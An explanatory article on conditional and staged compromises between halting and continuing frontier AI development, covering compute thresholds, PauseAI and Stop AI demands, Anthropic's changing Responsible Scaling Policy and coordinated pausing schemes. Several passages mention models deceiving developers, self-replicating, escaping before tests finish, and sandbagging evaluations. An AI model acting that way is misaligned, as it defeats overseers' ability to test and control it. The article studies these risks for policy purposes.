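# Conditional and staged compromises between halting AI development and continuing it

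## What each side wants and what a compromise must settle

Conditional and staged compromises on AI are proposals to stop or slow the development of more capable AI models under stated conditions or in steps. For example, a company might promise to stop training if a model fails a safety test, or two governments might each pause for as long as the other does. These proposals fall between the positions of two camps. Halt advocates want governments or companies to stop developing frontier AI (the most capable general AI models of the day) now, either for a long period or for good. Opponents of a halt, some of whom consider AI very dangerous, think that stopping now is infeasible or harmful.

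Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 3 September that US Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, along with a pause on advanced AI. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a looser term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

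### Compute and self-improvement

Most proposals for a halt work by controlling compute, the chips and chip-time used to train and run AI. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, through a huge amount of simple arithmetic. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is a rough measure of a training run's size. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take ten thousand H100s, a common AI chip, about a month. Analysts also measure the size of data centres with mixed hardware in H100-equivalents.

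Compute is convenient to regulate because large amounts of it are hard to hide. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that frontier AI depends on a few firms, such as ASML and TSMC, for the crucial machines and chips. Better algorithms, which are much harder to police, reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Carlsmith cites an estimate that this requirement has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth of it in about four and a half. A pause might slow algorithmic progress, and AI that does research might speed it up.

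People on both sides worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models, which then do the same. In a July 2026 letter, staff of several AI companies and others asked for tools that would let the world "pace" development (Fortune, 2026). They singled out the danger of AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. If that process takes hold, the time between the first clear warning and a model nobody can control could be short.

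### What halt advocates ask for

Stop AI makes the most far-reaching demand, that governments permanently ban smarter-than-human AI. It also wants every project working towards AGI shut down, including OpenAI's. The group formed in Oakland, California, in 2024 and practises civil resistance. According to Wikipedia's article *Stop AI*, police have arrested some members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

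Other halt advocates want a long halt that could eventually be lifted. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents such a treaty as a way to gain time to learn how to develop AI safely.

PauseAI, a protest and lobbying movement with groups in more than fifteen countries, also wants a treaty. PauseAI (2025) would forbid the training of a general AI model, unless someone can guarantee its safety, if it meets any one of these conditions:

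- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

These figures roughly match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which PauseAI (2024) named explicitly. Frontier models passed them long ago, so the treaty would now cover every new frontier model and many cheaper ones. It would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis.

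An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would approve new models before release. It would also license training runs above a much lower threshold, which PauseAI suggests setting at a billion parameters. Checks would include tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. In 2024 the group wanted every member of the United Nations to sign. By 2025 it still sought worldwide support, but through a faster process that no single country could veto, with the United States and China as the crucial parties.

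PauseAI would let training resume once people know how to build such models safely and keep them under democratic control. In *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?*, it asks in one place for a broad consensus that developers know how to proceed safely, and in another for "provably safe AI". The difference matters because experts could agree that a method is safe enough long before anyone could prove it. If aligning AI with human intentions proves impossible, PauseAI would never allow training to resume, so the pause it calls temporary could be permanent.

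ControlAI, a policy organisation that briefs legislators, wants to prohibit only superintelligence. Many public figures have signed a statement with the same aim, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories would keep the prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

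How much this position differs from a general halt depends on the definition of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses a lower threshold, covering any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A court could plausibly find that the best models of 2026 already meet that definition, in which case the ban would work much like a halt.

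Halt advocates also differ over whether to accept anything less than they ask for. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say that PauseAI would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared. They ask for a pause because a movement needs one clear demand. They also agree that a company or country pausing on its own is not a long-term answer. Holly Elmore, who directs the separate organisation PauseAI US, is much less accommodating. She argues in Shapira's interview *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers* that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic, the AI company that presents itself as the most safety-minded.

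### Why others oppose a halt

Some opponents doubt that the danger is real or near. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, dismisses human extinction as a sales story and expects a "magical age" instead. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, also treats the catastrophic scenarios as science fiction, but objects that they distract from harm that generative AI is doing now. Neither has much reason to support a halt to prevent extinction, though Marx might welcome restrictions for other reasons. Such people would have to concede less under a compromise with a trigger, because someone who is sure that no model will ever show a dangerous capability should expect to give up very little by promising to stop if one does.

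Some people who accept the danger still object to a pause because safe superintelligence might cure diseases and lengthen lives, and people who die during the pause would miss those benefits. Carlsmith discusses a model of this trade-off by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the model, *m* is the yearly chance of dying from causes that safe superintelligence would remove, and *r* is the chance that superintelligence built now would kill everyone. To a first approximation, another year of delay is worth it if *r* falls by more than *m* during that year. So even a 99% risk does not by itself justify waiting if waiting would not lower it.

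Bostrom puts *m* at 2.5% and concludes that people now alive should want at most a slowdown of a few years, starting once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high, since about 60 million of 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If the aim is humanity's survival rather than that of people now alive, the rate to use is the yearly risk of some other catastrophe that would end civilisation's prospects, which he puts at 0.1%. On these numbers, a pause has to lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to be justified. Carlsmith finds this easy to believe for the first few years and harder for decades. Both men favour some delay under ideal conditions and disagree mainly about its length. The calculation gives little support to an indefinite halt unless safety research keeps making progress throughout.

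Another fear is that development would not restart after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, attributes AI progress to Moore's law (the long-run improvement of chips) and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum, and wolajacy concludes that it "probably equals an AI winter", a long collapse of funding and interest that would leave only Moore's law to drive progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

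Three weeks earlier, the AI researcher Katja Grace had taken the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She sees little risk that a stopped AI industry would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about the technology if it is so valuable. She also finds it odd to run huge risks now to prevent a later society from making the decision. She compares this to a person on fire who does not want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. Grace also holds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with the stakes of regulating it too little.

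These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, since a winter could last ten or twenty years and still end. Earlier AI winters followed disappointment with what AI could do. A pause imposed by law would interrupt a technology that people already use and pay for, which makes a restart more likely than those precedents suggest. wolajacy's argument also fits poorly with another objection, hardware overhang. PauseAI quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who calculated that if the price-performance of AI chips keeps doubling every two and a half years, AI systems will run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty. Developers could then make a sudden and dangerous leap when the pause ended. Cheaper chips would also make restarting easier each year, so a longer pause would strengthen the overhang objection but weaken the fear of a permanent stop. To prevent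 overhang, PauseAI would pause relevant improvements in chips as well. That would remove the one force that wolajacy expects to survive, and so make a permanent stop a more reasonable fear.

A halt may also set back safety research. Researchers learn how advanced models misbehave partly by studying them, and a ban on training them would leave only older models to study. For this reason, PauseAI would let its agency approve some training runs, provided that someone can assure their safety. Carlsmith regards research on real AI systems, including research by AI itself, as the main use for the time a pause provides. Some halt advocates doubt that people can solve the safety problem at their present level of intelligence. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade.

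Another concern is that if the United States stops, China or another country may not, and the most capable AI may end up with a government that is less careful or more authoritarian. China is also suspicious, and called the American companies' appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. PauseAI concedes that no country will accept a long pause while others carry on, so it wants a treaty enforced by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action.

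Carlsmith shows with a simple example that this race need not be the prisoner's dilemma many people take it for. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If your rival is going to race, you have reason to race too, since your winning is both safer and better for you. If your rival is going to hold back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and victory may not be worth that. If it isn't, each side wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which the belief that the other side will cheat can be enough to start the race. The example works only if both governments believe the risk is this large. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race regardless,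 and may not want a deal at all.

Finally, a lasting halt could give states great power over computing. Tracking large clusters of AI chips affects few people, but as algorithms improve, smaller and cheaper machines become dangerous and the controls have to cover them too. PauseAI accepts this. It foresees models that might become superintelligent and cost a few thousand dollars or less to train, and asks governments to consider limits on publishing training algorithms and on advances in chip design. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody is doing secret algorithmic research would require surveillance that is itself extremely frightening. This is a strong argument against a halt of several decades, but a much weaker one against a halt of a few years, when controls on large data centres might be enough.

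### Capability restraint and the middle ground

Carlsmith's essay defends much of what halt advocates want, though he is not one of them. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and Elmore has called him a sellout for taking the job. The essay is about what he calls capability restraint, the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. He thinks safe development depends partly on this ability, along with progress in safety research and the ability to measure risk.

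Restraint in this sense covers more than a halt. A company with a lead over its competitors can use the lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning" a lead, or it can drop out of the race. A regulator can require all the companies in one country to slow down, and countries can slow down together by treaty or under threat. Carlsmith also separates "red-lighting", which stops development, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. A plan to stop all development needs only red-lighting. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, together with a realistic way of meeting them, and thinks it a mistake to picture one long pause after which the race goes on as before.

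Within a country, Carlsmith would have developers submit a safety case to a neutral body that could refuse permission. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation regulators similarly certify aircraft that they don't build. Such a system of review is harder to set up between rival states, because an American company would have to show its most valuable secrets to inspectors who might pass them to China. Carlsmith is unsure this problem can be solved, but he still wants governments to start "building the brakes" so that they can stop AI development if the evidence of danger grows. He disagrees with people who would give up safety research to campaign only for a ban, and with people who would demand something like formal proof of safety before lifting one.

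Many people hold positions between the two camps and disagree about who should move first. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but opposes a strategy centred on getting companies to stop on their own. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single company that ends if no one else joins. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many signatories of the July letter do not want a pause now; the companies want the option of slowing down later, with the support of a third party.

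### The parts of a compromise

Any proposal of this kind has to settle five matters.

- The trigger is the observation that obliges a developer or a state to act. It may be a test result, an incident or an expert judgement. Under the treaty in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, for example, a pause begins when AI safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. An immediate halt has no need of a trigger.
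- The required action can be anything from tighter security or a delay before the next model to the end of all frontier training.
- The parties bound may be one company, all companies in a country, the United States and China, or every state.
- The verifier checks whether the trigger has occurred and whether the parties have acted. A company can do this for itself, or leave it to outside testers, a regulator or foreign inspectors.
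- The resume condition is what someone must show before the paused work may restart. Sanders and Casar would end their pause on advanced AI, though not their ban on superintelligence, once a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Congress could bring that about within a few years. PauseAI's condition depends on a scientific result that nobody can schedule.

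The following sections judge each compromise by what the two camps would need from it. Halt advocates will first ask whether it acts before the danger point, the stage after which stopping would no longer prevent a disaster. A test that detects a dangerous capability only after training has finished may come too late. Governments may also act too late. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Halt advocates will also ask whether the compromise binds anyone, or whether a company can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Finally, they will ask whether the compromise makes a full halt more or less likely. A partial measure can build the inspections and trust that a halt would need, but it can also persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem. PauseAI warns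 that a national pause that lets worse actors reach AGI first, or an international one without proper enforcement, might be worse than no pause.

Opponents of a halt need to know whether work can continue while there is no evidence of danger, whether any restriction also applies to their rivals, and whether it will end. A restriction with no realistic condition for resuming work will look to them like a permanent ban.

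Some of these demands are compatible. An agreement that binds China as firmly as the United States would largely satisfy both sides on enforcement. The hardest conflict is over timing. Halt advocates want action before the danger point, while opponents want work to continue until there is evidence of danger. A compromise can satisfy both only if that evidence appears before the danger point, early enough to act on. The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. PauseAI would keep training stopped until it is shown to be safe, while most opponents would let it continue until it is shown to be dangerous.

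## Company promises to stop if a model becomes dangerous

An if-then commitment is a company's promise to take a stated protective step if an AI model shows a stated capability. If the company cannot take the step in time, it stops training or releasing models until it can. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. He later explained it for policymakers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

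### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment works in four steps:

1. The company names a "tripwire" capability. Here, the model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. The company tests its models for that capability. Ideally, testers would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they succeeded, but this would mean making real weapons. Some testers use harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials. More often they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, and if it does badly, they conclude that it could not replace an expert adviser.
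3. If a model has the capability, the company must have two safeguards in place. Determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal the model's weights (its trained parameters). Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.
4. If the company lacks these safeguards, it may not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when tests showed a model getting close to the tripwire.

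Work can resume once the safeguards exist. Karnofsky thought this arrangement could appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will come, since those who expect it soon would get safeguards and sceptics would have to accept little more than testing. He also hoped that companies would try out rules that governments could later enforce. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by another early supporter, argued that the policies made a pause more likely but could not replace regulation.

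### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By March 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or to hold back their release, "whenever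 our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the rules for the relevant level.

The company planned to test its models every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra compute. It wanted the tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still need another 50% to become dangerous.

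If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. After a false alarm, it could write better tests and continue. If the model was close to the dangerous level, Anthropic would wait until it had defined the next safety level and put the required security in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during that time.

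The policy had gaps from the beginning. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

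Even so, many people took the policy as a firm promise, and Anthropic encouraged them to. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the UK government, states that the system "implicitly requires" the company to pause training temporarily if safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

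### Other companies and the problem of rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay compares their stopping clauses as they stood in 2024. OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. It would release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was "medium" or below, and would continue developing one only if that rating was "high" or below. The rule was fairly clear, although OpenAI assigned the ratings itself.

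Google DeepMind's commitment was more flexible. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or release on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It could therefore continue while testing more closely. It also decided case by case which safeguards a dangerous capability required, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had tied safeguards to levels in advance.

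A company that stops on its own may be overtaken, so the designers of these policies suggested escape clauses. METR's original proposal would let a developer continue if its rivals posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's essay offered a looser version, in which a company could drop its commitments if a rival that did not share them was close to building more capable models.

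Williams and Freund found that the second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, extended the emergency exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the company's commitments had been conditional in principle. Such a clause protects a careful company from being left behind, but it also allows a single careless rival to release every other company from its promise.

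### The change of February 2026

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and set public but non-binding safety goals. The industry recommendations are much more demanding, and include security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

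The new policy requires delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
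- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither rule applies in a close race against even one careless competitor, which is the situation halt advocates fear most. However, Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update on its policy page that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

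Anthropic also changed its policy on AI that does AI research. Under the previous policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage as a precaution. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped both the threshold and the requirement. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now only recommends that the whole industry make a case of this kind, and only at a higher level of capability.

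Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the overhaul in its announcement. The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic adds that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

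Anthropic had trouble determining how much biological risk its models posed. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out before such studies could finish.

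Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gives a more detailed defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect those models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business almost as severely. He thinks a company that paused alone while the evidence was still unclear would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. A slowdown might be right if everyone else slowed down too, but he does not find that plausible.

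Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into very expensive measures or a pause. This gave the company a reason to decide that it had not. Williams and Freund cite removing this incentive as one argument for the change. The incentive would exist under any policy that lets a developer decide when its own promise applies.

### What critics object to

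Many critics doubt that a company has made a promise if it can change the terms. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected radical revisions, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. In his post, however, he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

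An earlier, smaller amendment also supports the critics. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 first applied to one of its models, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but a company that can remove a requirement for that reason just as it falls due can also remove one because it is inconvenient.

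Anthropic also judges its own compliance, and Williams and Freund think that for now it "will effectively be grading its own homework." Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The February policy required outside review of a risk report only if it covered a highly capable model and left out a lot of important information. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review.

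In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the promised sixfold margin. The delay hardly matters, but the margin was supposed to make it safe to continue training between tests. Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It judged the danger minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months.

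Even a company that never changed its policy could set the threshold for stopping too high. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what people would have written in 2020. It imagines a promise to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims, and argues that companies should pause because models have now done this or come close. The trigger was chosen in hindsight, and someone writing in 2020 might have chosen a different one. But the example shows how behaviour that once seemed alarming can become normal before anyone has promised to act on it.

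Halt advocates also complain that safety policies lend credibility to companies that keep developing AI. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, reports that the statement received over 1,000 signatures and that the flotation raised more than $81 billion, valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

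The signatories include Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, also signed, including Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the e/acc movement. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitments to pause on its own and for lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The statement mentions weakened pledges but does not include a call for a pause, and it criticises Anthropic's lobbying as an attempt to get "self-serving regulation". Opponents of regulation could sign that as readily as supporters. The coalition shows a shared distrust of Anthropic but offers little evidence that accelerationists would accept an enforceable promise to stop.

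Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) made a more direct challenge the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He is unsure whether being safer than your competitors can justify building a technology that threatens everyone, but he argues that anyone who does so must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Williams and Freund, who are much friendlier to the policy, agree to some extent. If Anthropic cannot stop because others will not, its own reasoning implies that it should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

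### What the promises achieved

The best argument for if-then commitments is that they made companies build things that a later pause would need. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with weapons. Karnofsky believes the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) without something very like its if-then policy. Many departments had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal and an official who could press them to meet it. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

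The policy also led Anthropic to work harder to protect its model weights, including by limiting how quickly data can leave its systems. This would help in a pause because someone who stole a paused model's weights could keep developing it. Karnofsky worries that the company may have neglected more routine security as a result. He is not a neutral source, but his doubts about the policy's benefits make his account more believable.

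Governments have also borrowed from the policies. Laws in California and New York, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, have begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. This is partly what Karnofsky had hoped for, although requiring developers to publish a plan is much weaker than requiring them to stop.

His defenders can also point out that the old promise might have failed in a worse way. Williams and Freund write that if Anthropic had reached a threshold without the safeguards, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used its escape clause and argued, perhaps wrongly, that it was adding little to the risk. They think it was better to drop the promise openly, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to keep it. But they see a drawback, since a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed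 governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the decision to go ahead would have much less effect.

### Promises without an outside enforcer

Anthropic kept its promise while that meant building classifiers and tightening security, at what it called reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise when it saw that the next steps might mean stopping for years. Nobody can know whether it would have paused, because it changed the policy before a pause was required. This is only one company, but companies have also abandoned simpler promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, then gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026.

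The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Williams and Freund also fear that other developers will follow Anthropic in weakening their promises but publish less about their risks than Anthropic does.

The 2023 policy's one real attraction for halt advocates was that, if the tests worked, it could have taken effect before a model became dangerous. It required Anthropic to test models during training and to have security in place before a dangerous model existed. But it bound Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic agreed, and the 2026 version does not necessarily require Anthropic to stop anything in a close race. The classifiers and security would be useful in a wider halt, though a company with a good reputation for safety may also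 make a halt seem less necessary.

Opponents of a halt have less to complain about, because work continues until there is evidence of danger and a pause ends when the safeguards are ready. Their main objection to the 2023 promise was that it did not bind rivals. Anthropic has now largely addressed that objection by making its duty to delay depend on what rivals do. To satisfy halt advocates as well, someone outside the companies would have to decide when the condition for stopping had been met and have the power to make all of them stop.

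## Pauses triggered by capability tests or incidents

A conditional pause can bind several developers at once. A dangerous discovery at one company then also stops similar work at its competitors, so nobody falls behind by stopping first. The trigger may be a failed test or an incident, such as an AI model breaking into another organisation's computers without being told to.

### Coordinated pausing

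Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), designed a scheme of this kind for frontier developers. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to create biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
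3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and builds safeguards, preferably under the eye of an outside body.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

Each new failure starts the process again. A company cannot restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, so members would have to keep their frontier models closed.

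Alaga and Schuett leave the hardest definitions to later research: which test results count as a failure, and how similar a competitor's model must be before work on it stops. Depending on how broadly similarity is defined, a pause could stop the whole industry or let most competitors carry on.

The scheme comes in four versions, which give the power to test, enforce and decide to different people.

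| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside tester | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
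| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest to start, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other options. Under a pausing agreement, a company could still pay the penalty and continue development. They think a mutual auditor strikes a good balance between what society needs and what companies might accept, although each company would have to trust one organisation with decisions that could cost it billions of dollars. If companies hired different auditors instead, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test, because the leading companies would have to wait while it caught up.

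A pausing agreement may also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and some scholars and practitioners think a joint pause would break American and European rules. Alaga and Schuett take no position on this, but suggest that each company could sign a separate contract with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum would make pausing a condition of membership. This might not be enough, since courts sometimes treat separate contracts with a shared intermediary as an agreement between rivals. A government could remove the doubt by granting an exemption, as governments have done in other industries, or by making the pause compulsory.

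### The case for waiting for a trigger

Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, but they disagree about which systems those are. They could still support a conditional pause if they agreed on what evidence would settle the question, whereas supporting an immediate halt means accepting one side's answer. A conditional pause should also be easier to introduce because companies would not have to give up anything they are already doing. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though much of that agreement may depend on the word "sufficiently".

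A later pause could also be more useful, because safety researchers would have stronger models to study and society would have had more practice in handling them. On this view, a pause that follows a frightening test result might hold for as long as researchers need, because people are more willing to accept the sacrifices of stopping when they can see the danger. A halt that begins before the evidence is clear could collapse after a year or two.

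Supporters of triggered pauses admit that an immediate halt is simpler to explain than a rule with thresholds, harder to game, and less likely to come too late. Most of the replies start with the last point.

One objection is that a model may become dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it. A rule based on test results fails if the model escapes before the test is over or deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Supporters answer that both are very hard to do, so a model should show dangerous abilities on an easier test first. For example, the rule could require a pause once a model completes 10 of 12 tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help. This answer is convincing if abilities grow gradually, but critics think the step from a good general assistant to a system that can run a company or escape from its developer may be very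 small.

Algorithmic progress could also weaken a pause triggered by a failed test. Governments might forbid training runs of a similar size, but others could reach the same capability with less compute or by improving models that companies had already released. At the rate Carlsmith cites, with the compute requirement halving every eight months, a limit set at a quarter of the dangerous amount would be safe for only sixteen months. Supporters of such pauses would keep testing the strongest models during the pause and tighten the limit as needed. An immediate halt has the same weakness, as they point out, but starting earlier leaves more time before it matters.

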